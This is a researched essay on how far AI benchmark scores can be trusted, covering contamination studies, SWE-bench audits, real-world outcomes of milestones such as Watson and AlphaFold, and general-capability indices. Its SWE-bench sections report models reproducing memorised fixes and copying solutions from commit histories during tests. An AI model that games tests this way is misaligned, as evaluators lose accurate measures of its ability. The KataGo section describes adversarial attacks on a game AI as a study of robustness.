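The average score varied by about 14 points depending on which photos were chosen, roughly the gap between the best and worst programs in the study, excluding AlexNet and others at its level. The set meant to match the original was the hardest of the three, even though workers had picked its photos about as often as the original ones (71%). This may be partly due to noise, because a photo's percentage can be based on as few as ten workers. The pool contained many poor photos, so a photo that seven out of ten workers picked was probably a slightly worse example than that figure suggests.

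The preserved ranking is good evidence that progress on ImageNet reflected real improvement on photos of that kind. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the possibility that tuning helped every program equally.

### New problems in school arithmetic

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) found the other pattern in language models. The researchers had people write GSM1k, a set of problems matching GSM8K, the set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The writers worked without help from language models. They saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to produce new ones with a given number of steps. Second solvers and reviewers rejected about a third of the 2,108 drafts. The researchers then dropped more so that the answers would be about as large as those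 in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

Their checks on difficulty are a good model for other tests:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models whose training data are older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

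Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Contamination or targeting explains the drops much better than difficulty does, because they were confined to some families and people found the new problems no harder than the old ones.

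Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the problems in GSM1k, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only model in its family that showed no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the original test out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

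They promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so it may no longer be fresh for newer models.

### Changing the names and numbers

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, but changing the numbers lowered it. The researchers suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

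They also found it striking that scores varied so much between the 50 versions. One model's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But each version had only 100 questions. If a model is right 80% of the time, luck alone could spread its 50 scores over about 18 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the original models. Because fifty versions of one problem are not independent tests, their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty. Only eight models then showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.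 In five of the eight, the change was also not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short program.

This weakens the original conclusion considerably, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models had no drop. With only 100 original problems, the margin of error around a score of 80% is about 8 points, so the study could easily have missed a drop the size of those in GSM1k.

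Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops when they added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted those five from the total. Scores fell by up to 65% on problems like this, and even OpenAI's o1-preview dropped significantly. Długosz and colleagues did not retest these problems. Ordinary school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so the models may have learned to use every number they see. That is a real weakness, but it is weak evidence of whether they had memorized GSM8K.

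### A repetition on 2026 models

By mid-2024 the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, so repeating the test with current models would teach us little. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) uses harder material. It repeats the MaxxBench experiment, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updates the scoring to match.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
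|---|---|---|
| Score on the original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Score on the altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The paper takes these drops as a sign that the models may be overfitted to the original tasks. That could be right, because some of the changes are tiny, such as requiring lowercase filenames, and shouldn't make a task much harder. But the two models dropped by about the same amount and kept their order, which would also happen if the changed tasks were harder. GSM1k had human scores and models with older training data to settle whether its new questions were harder. Here, separate scores for the tiny and larger changes would help.

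### Looking for the test in the model

Researchers check for contamination by looking for traces of the test in the model itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items can get into training data, including through copies of the benchmark's files, through blog posts and teaching materials that keep a problem's structure, and through collections of practice questions.

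One check measures the probability a model assigns to the exact text of the test. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the test a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it on artificial data about solution steps, which may have taught it how to solve GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. Another model family's training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet its scores showed almost no drop.

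A second check is to hide part of a question, such as an answer choice, and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this check to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and concluded that newly generated problems resist contamination better than existing benchmarks. But the models could sometimes guess the hidden choice from a pattern in the others, so a correct guess doesn't prove a model has seen the question.

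Models reciting test questions is more convincing evidence that the questions leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four *base models*, which have had only general training, by giving them some test questions and letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test, with the official answers. The paper counts a question as leaked only if the whole question and its answer match the test. By that standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reproduced a typing error from it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9%.

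The paper then marks every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. This penalty is too harsh to show which model is best, because it also penalizes ERNIE for questions it could have solved without having seen them. The published figures are enough to calculate ERNIE's score on the questions it did not recite.

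| Test | Recited | Original score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it hadn't recited. It may have seen those too, so the last column doesn't prove that it could solve them unaided. The recitation shows that these scores can't be trusted, and measuring what the model can do would require fresh questions.

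Contamination raises a score by an amount that depends on the model and on how much test material was in its training data. In a controlled experiment on competition mathematics, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) estimated that including a single copy of the test in the training data improved results more than any amount of extra computing could have without it. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect. The models had at most 344 million parameters, so the effect may differ in size for commercial models, which are far larger.

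### Faulty questions in SWE-bench

Comparing results on old and new questions assumes that both sets measure ability properly. Two audits in 2026 showed how wrong this assumption can be. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro take tasks from the history of real software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the problem was fixed, and its own fix must pass tests that it can't see.

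OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for things the model had not been asked to do. For example, one description covered a single bug while its tests covered three.

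These faults affect 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and make scores understate models' ability. If the other problems are sound, a model that solved all of those and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and one that solved only 90% of the sound problems would score 75%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The same faults can also inflate scores, because a model that has memorized the original fix can produce what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6 points to its score. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included the software version that might have introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.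 OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the effect on scores is unknown. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own measurements on the benchmark, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). The new tasks had been made in a similar way to the old ones and had similar faults.

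The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14 of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Up to 9 of those could come from tasks whose tests check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. The other 5 or more must come from tasks with different faults, which a model might pass by guessing well, by following the project's conventions or by knowing the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during the test.

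### Systems fitted to the type of question

Fresh questions can't show whether developers fitted a system to the type of question. A program that turned school arithmetic problems into equations could do as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K and be useless for anything else. Every hidden ARC puzzle was new to the contest entries, and highly targeted systems still won.

Testers can learn more by changing the type of question slightly, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with irrelevant clauses and MaxxBench did with new requirements. But the more they change, the harder it is to keep the difficulty the same. It helps to have people try both versions. If a change hardly affects people but lowers a model's score by 20 points, it reveals a weakness in the model, even if every other model shares it. Recht and colleagues made this comparison for CIFAR-10 and found that the new photos that were hardest for programs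 were not significantly harder for people. The programs therefore had a real weakness, although tuning to the old test was probably not the cause.

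## Milestones compared with what followed in practical use

A system that does well on fresh questions may still be useless outside the test. Most people care about a milestone because of what it seems to promise, such as better medical care or cars that drive themselves. Checking whether the promise came true takes three steps:

1. Name the use. Find out what the developers or the press said the system would do, for whom and by when.
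2. Find out what people tried, including projects that ended quietly.
3. Find out why it worked or failed.

Failures usually happen because the test left out part of the real job:

- *Changed inputs*: real data look different from the test data.
- *Unstated requirements*: the job demands something that the test didn't score.
- *Rare cases*: situations too uncommon to appear in the test cause serious errors.
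- *Poor fit with how people work*: the answers are good, but using the system costs people too much time or trouble.

### Watson, from trivia to cancer care

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!, in which contestants name the thing that a clue describes. Chu-Carroll and Fan, in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*, explain how IBM adapted Watson to these clues. They found that all but 5.3% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so Watson searched for articles that matched the clue and used their titles as possible answers.

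This design also worked outside the quiz show. With the same settings, Watson answered 59.3% of a sample of Jeopardy! clues and 49.4% of factual questions from TREC, a long-running series of research evaluations. The second score was higher than that of almost every system built for TREC. But like the Jeopardy! clues, the TREC questions were short and factual, and 98% of their non-numeric answers were Wikipedia titles.

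Within days of the match, IBM announced a medical version of Watson, which Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* said could be ready in 18 months. A doctor would ask about a patient, and Watson would search journals, reference works and earlier cases for an answer. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School* reported that Mark Kris, an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, expected Watson to be ready to assist doctors there in late 2013.

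The first problem was the input. A quiz clue is a sentence or two of clean text, while a patient's record can run to hundreds of pages of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson adviser before shelving it. In Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the project's leader said that teaching a machine to read a record was much harder than anyone had thought. The project's problems weren't only technical, as an audit also found violations of purchasing rules.

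Jeopardy! also tested Watson only on questions with one right answer that somebody had already written down. In cancer care, doctors often disagree about the best treatment for a patient, and IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* notes that the literature sometimes doesn't contain it. IBM therefore had doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering tell Watson what to recommend. The resulting product, Watson for Oncology, passed on one American hospital's preferences and did not learn from whether patients lived or died. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with it in only about 33% of cases and decided not to buy it.

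Agreement between Watson and doctors was higher elsewhere. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Hospital teams chose a treatment that Watson had marked "recommended" or "for consideration" in 81.5% of cases, but one marked "recommended" in only 52.7%. In about one case in ten, they chose a treatment that Watson advised against. These figures measure only agreement, so they can't show whether Watson improved anyone's care.

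Fortune (2018) described a report on internal documents that mentioned "unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them to training on hypothetical patients. IBM disputed the account. By then, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to MM+M. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business (SiliconANGLE, *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners*, 2022).

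Watson for Oncology may still have helped where patients had no better alternative. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The manager who reported this worked for the company that owned most of the hospital, but a leading hospital's advice was plausibly better than a generalist's guess.

### The desert race and commercial driving

In October 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in Nevada, in a race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. No vehicle had covered eight miles in the first race the year before. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, a goal the military missed by a wide margin.

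Commercial self-driving took longer than many enthusiasts expected. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team in 2005. The project became Waymo, which launched a paid ride service near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with safety drivers on board. It opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. The two launches came 13 and 15 years after Stanford's win.

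The race left out most of what makes city driving hard. The course had no pedestrians, traffic lights or ordinary traffic, and DARPA gave each team a file of GPS points marking the route two hours before the start. It was also far too short to reveal rare failures. If a vehicle drives $n$ miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$ per mile, because

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05 .$$

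The five vehicles that finished drove 660 miles in total. Even if none had made a mistake, that distance could not rule out an average of one serious failure every 220 miles. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven, so showing that a machine is no worse would take about 240 million miles without a death.

The race was nevertheless an advance, and Google built on the experience of people who had taken part. The race was good evidence that the method could be extended to other kinds of driving, but it gave almost no indication of how long that would take.

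### Go programs with a hidden weakness

KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to exploit KataGo's mistakes. This attacker was not good at Go, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In its main strategy, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

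Expert players could copy the strategy and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Defending against it is easier still. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that people can easily teach novices to do it. They tried three ways of repairing the weakness:

- *Practice on difficult positions.* KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But a retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo did a great deal of searching before each move. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, with less searching, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.
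- *Repeated attack and defense.* The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new one won 81% of games against it after less than 5% as much training computation.
- *A different kind of neural network.* The researchers built a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. Ring attacks beat it too.

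KataGo's training probably missed this rare case because it learned by playing itself, and a copy of itself was unlikely to try a strategy that looks so bad. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely remaining cause, though they did not test it directly. The repairs did make some attacks harder, especially when KataGo had more time to search.

Whether the weakness matters depends on the use. A Go professional can still learn a lot by analyzing ordinary games with KataGo. But good average performance is little reassurance in a task such as fraud detection, where people profit from finding cases the system gets wrong.

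### An eye-disease test in Thai clinics

In 2016 Google researchers reported in the medical journal JAMA that a neural network could examine photographs of the back of the eye and detect diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, about as well as ophthalmologists. Thailand seemed a good place to use it because the country had few specialists and patients could wait weeks for a result.

In a 2020 paper, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described the system's use in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of about 1,800 images as too poor to grade. Nurses then had to refer the patient to a specialist, even if they could see nothing wrong, and for some patients this meant an unnecessary trip and time off work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

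The inputs had changed, and the system did not fit well with how the clinics worked. Neither problem means that the network was bad at recognizing the disease. In a larger study of Thailand's national screening program, reported by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues in 2022, the system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists reading the same patients' images caught 85%. The test had measured accuracy roughly correctly, but it gave little indication of how lighting, referral rules or internet connections would affect the system's use.

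### AlphaFold, from a contest to the laboratory

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists often need to know that shape to work out what the protein does. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, is a held-out test because it gives teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not yet published.

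CASP scores a prediction by the share of amino acids placed close to their true positions. If $P_d$ is the percentage within $d$ ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), the score is

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}.$$

AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program, reached a median score of 92.4 in a 2020 protein structure prediction contest, whose organizers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. DeepMind had designed the network around proteins and trained it on known structures, so its success was only weak evidence of general capability. The result was still strong evidence that the program would be useful, because laboratories needed almost exactly what the contest tested.

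Researchers began using AlphaFold's predictions in the laboratory before the contest was over. X-ray experiments record only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, and a good prediction can supply the rest. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the entries, said that AlphaFold's prediction had let his group solve in half an hour a structure it had been unable to solve for a decade. DeepMind released the code in July 2021, along with a database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures within about a year.

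In a 2023 paper, Thomas Terwilliger and other independent researchers compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data. Many matched closely, but some were wrong in places where AlphaFold had assigned very high confidence. The researchers recommend treating a prediction as a hypothesis that speeds up an experiment but doesn't replace it. Proteins also move and bind to other molecules, which the 2020 contest scores barely covered, so developing a new drug from a predicted shape still takes much more work.

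### Mathematics, from contests to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medalists to mark its model's answers.

There were good reasons to doubt that success on contest problems would lead to research. Contest setters know that their problems have fairly short solutions, while an open problem may have none. In an early claim that turned out to be wrong, an OpenAI executive wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. The result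 was a useful literature search, not new mathematics.

Less than a year later, OpenAI claimed ten sets of new results from an internal version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the list. It includes a tighter limit on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain algebras uniquely determine the groups behind them. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. People then used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.

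Astra also wrote each proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Anyone can run that check without trusting OpenAI or the model. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so a mathematician still has to read the statement and its definitions, which takes much less work than checking a whole proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the results "a big deal" and thezvi wrote that they were "looking good", but early reactions like these are weaker evidence than a careful review of each statement. Users also got two released models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, to prove one of the ten results, that "non-sofic" groups exist. That supports the result, though a proof is much easier to find when you know one exists.

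Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but without the number of failures, nobody can calculate Astra's success rate. The $2,000 also leaves out the cost of those attempts. Even so, the ten successes are much better evidence of research ability than a contest medal, because nobody could have trained the model on proofs that did not exist.

### Coding tests and finished software

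A fix that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified might not be good enough for the project to use, even if every problem in the benchmark were sound. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without knowing whether a model or a person had written them.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of a comparison group of 47 human-written fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

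The adjustment is uncertain. The 68% figure is based on only 47 fixes, so its margin of error is about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, the adjusted rate would be 50%, but it could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An earlier METR review of much larger changes covered only one model and 18 tasks, and METR's own staff judged the code.

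In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after they adopted AI tools. They compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
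|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that a stage combines AI output $X$ and human effort $H$ with equal weight, and that both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

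$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling $X$ raises the stage's output $Y$ by 21%, but making $X$ infinite raises it by only 26% unless people also do more. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but any positive weight on human effort puts a ceiling on $Y$.

Use of the finished products grew even less. Most of the four app marketplaces in the study had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were poor or customers didn't find them. They also couldn't see most of the software that companies write for themselves. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which accompanies another study of GitHub, shows a similar gap. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

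### What one could have known on the day

When the results came out in these cases, readers could already tell whether the test used the same inputs as the job, whether its scoring covered what users needed, and whether users could catch a wrong answer before it did harm.

| Result and intended use | Same inputs? | Scoring covered the job? | Errors easy to catch? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
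| Watson, cancer care | No | No | Only by specialists | IBM sold much of the business |
| Desert race, commercial driving | No | No | No | Driverless service after 15 years |
| Go programs, play against any opponent | No | No | No | Simple attacks still work |
| Eye-disease network, screening | Partly | Accuracy only | Partly | Early trouble, then good accuracy |
| AlphaFold, protein structures | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by experiment | Wide use within about a year |
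| Contest mathematics, open problems | Mostly | Proofs, but not choice of problem | Yes, by checking the proof | New results within about a year |
| Coding tests, finished software | Mostly | No | Partly, by review | Much more code, few more releases |

AlphaFold and mathematics, the two clearest successes, did well on all three. The amount of targeting was a much weaker predictor of practical success. AlphaFold was as specialized as Watson, but its developers had aimed it at a test that closely resembled the practical work. Targeting therefore weakens a claim that a system is general much more than a claim that it will be useful for the tested task.

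The table has only seven cases, and it is easier to see what a test left out once the failure has happened. A fairer trial would be to fill in the first three columns for new milestones now and the last column in five years.

### Slow adoption and famous failures

Slow adoption doesn't prove that a system lacks ability, because customers have to hear about it, regulators may have to approve it, and organizations may have to change how they work. The proofs from Sol and Fable suggest that released models could already do some research mathematics before anyone had asked them the right questions. Rapid adoption can also mislead. More than 50 hospitals had signed up for Watson for Oncology before any independent study showed that it helped patients.

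The results of people who seriously tried to use the system are more informative. If they get good results, its slow spread is probably due to cost, habit or regulation. If they give up after years of work and millions of dollars, as MD Anderson did, the system probably lacks something the job requires, though bad management can also cause a project to fail.

Famous failures are also a selected sample. Journalists had good reason to investigate Watson, which IBM had advertised for years, but a contest method that becomes a routine part of a product rarely makes the news. If half of all milestones lead to practical use and failures are three times as likely to become famous, three-quarters of the famous cases will be failures. Estimating the real success rate requires choosing the milestones before looking at the outcomes, for instance by following up every DARPA challenge or every CASP winner.

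## Whether scores still track general ability once everyone trains for the test

AI companies now prepare their leading models for dozens of tests at once, and researchers disagree about what the scores still measure. Chollet argues that developers can get a high score on any task they know about, so tests should measure how efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Others argue that even heavily targeted tests say something about general capability, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others.

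### Learning what nobody prepared for

Chollet distinguishes *system-centric generalization*, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from *developer-aware generalization*, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photos and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. All 1,000 photos are new to the finished program, but the engineer fitted the rules to them, so only other photos can test developer-aware generalization. The same applies to whole tasks. Chollet thinks that large collections of tests don't measure flexibility, because developers know every task in them in advance.

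He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His formula has four main ingredients for each task:

- *Skill* is the level of performance the system reaches.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how much of a good solution the system still has to work out, given what its developers built in and the simplest solution that works in training.
- *Priors* are the share of a good solution that the system contains before training starts.
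- *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training.

Each task contributes roughly

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}},$$

and the formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value more. Suppose two systems reach the same skill with an experience of 0.3. One has priors of 0.2 and faces a difficulty of 0.5, so its ratio is 1. The other has more of the solution built in, with priors of 0.6 and a difficulty of 0.2, and its ratio is only 0.22. A program with a complete handwritten solution has a difficulty of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

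Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. No general procedure can calculate that length, so the formula can only be approximated.

He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, doubts that intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The difference matters for milestones because a model that learned slowly from an enormous amount of data might still be able to do many things, including some that nobody prepared it for.

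### Scores that rise together

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models on eight tests of general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and other subjects. They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, the first component, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together for about 97%.

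An example with three tests shows how this works. Suppose that many models take tests in math, coding and reading, and that each pair of tests has a correlation of $r$. To put the scores on the same scale, convert them to standard deviations above or below the average. Because the three correlations are equal, the first component gives each test the same weight, and its share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+2r}{3},$$

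which is 80% if $r$ is 0.7. A model's general level is then its average over the three tests, and the *residual* on each test is its score minus that average.

Now suppose one developer targets the coding test and raises its model's score on it by 1.5. Assume there are enough other models that this doesn't change the correlations.

| | Math | Coding | Reading | General level | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
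| Before targeting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After targeting coding | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5, +1.0, −0.5 |
| After targeting all three equally | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a developer targets one test, the model gets a large positive residual on that test, but its general level also rises by a third of the gain. The model then looks weak at math and reading, although it is as good at them as before. If the developer targets all three tests equally, the residuals stay at zero and the whole gain looks like an increase in general ability. Residuals can therefore reveal uneven preparation, but not preparation that raises all the scores equally.

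Ruan and colleagues also used general scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning on tasks that take many steps. This is better evidence of a shared signal than the correlations alone, because the agent tests were not among the eight. Programming scores contributed most to the prediction, though, so it may depend on a narrower skill than general capability.

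### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put this shared signal on a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 tests, most of which any given model has never taken. It connects them through models that have taken more than one test, which show how hard the tests are relative to each other. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each test, so that a model with capability $C$ has an expected score of

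$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

on a test of difficulty $D$, where $a$ controls how steep the curve is. Suppose that $a$ is 1 for two tests and an old model scores 50% on the easier one. A new model scores 90% on the easier test and 50% on the harder one. The new model is then 2.2 units more capable than the old one, and the harder test is 2.2 units more difficult than the easier one. The old model would be expected to score 10% on the harder test, even though nobody has tried it.

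Combining tests into one index lets researchers compare models from different years, even after the older tests have become too easy. But the method assumes a single scale, so producing an index doesn't prove that one general ability exists. Epoch AI describes its work on combining tests as an early attempt.

Correlations between tests independently support the assumption. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If each category depended on a separate skill, the correlation between categories should be much lower, unless developers had improved all those skills together.

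Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines the differences in models' scores that general capability doesn't explain. The first component accounted for about half the variance in the data behind the index, less than in the study by Ruan and colleagues. The second was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Models rank high on it if they do well at operating a computer and completing long tasks, relative to video, visual puzzles and the hardest math. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

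This fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and agents. As in the three-test example, it means only that Claude models are weaker at math than expected from their general level, not that they are bad at math. The evidence is also weak, because the component barely passed the comparison with random data and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from similar models.

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents did not also make its models exceptional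 at advanced math.

### The same training for every model

If developers have prepared their models to different degrees, one remedy is to give every model the same preparation before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models. They estimated the lead of the newer models, those trained after November 2023, with the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r .$$

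Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing used in the original training, and $r$ is the accuracy from random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above $r$ once $\log C$ passes the threshold $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead in accuracy for the same amount of computing.

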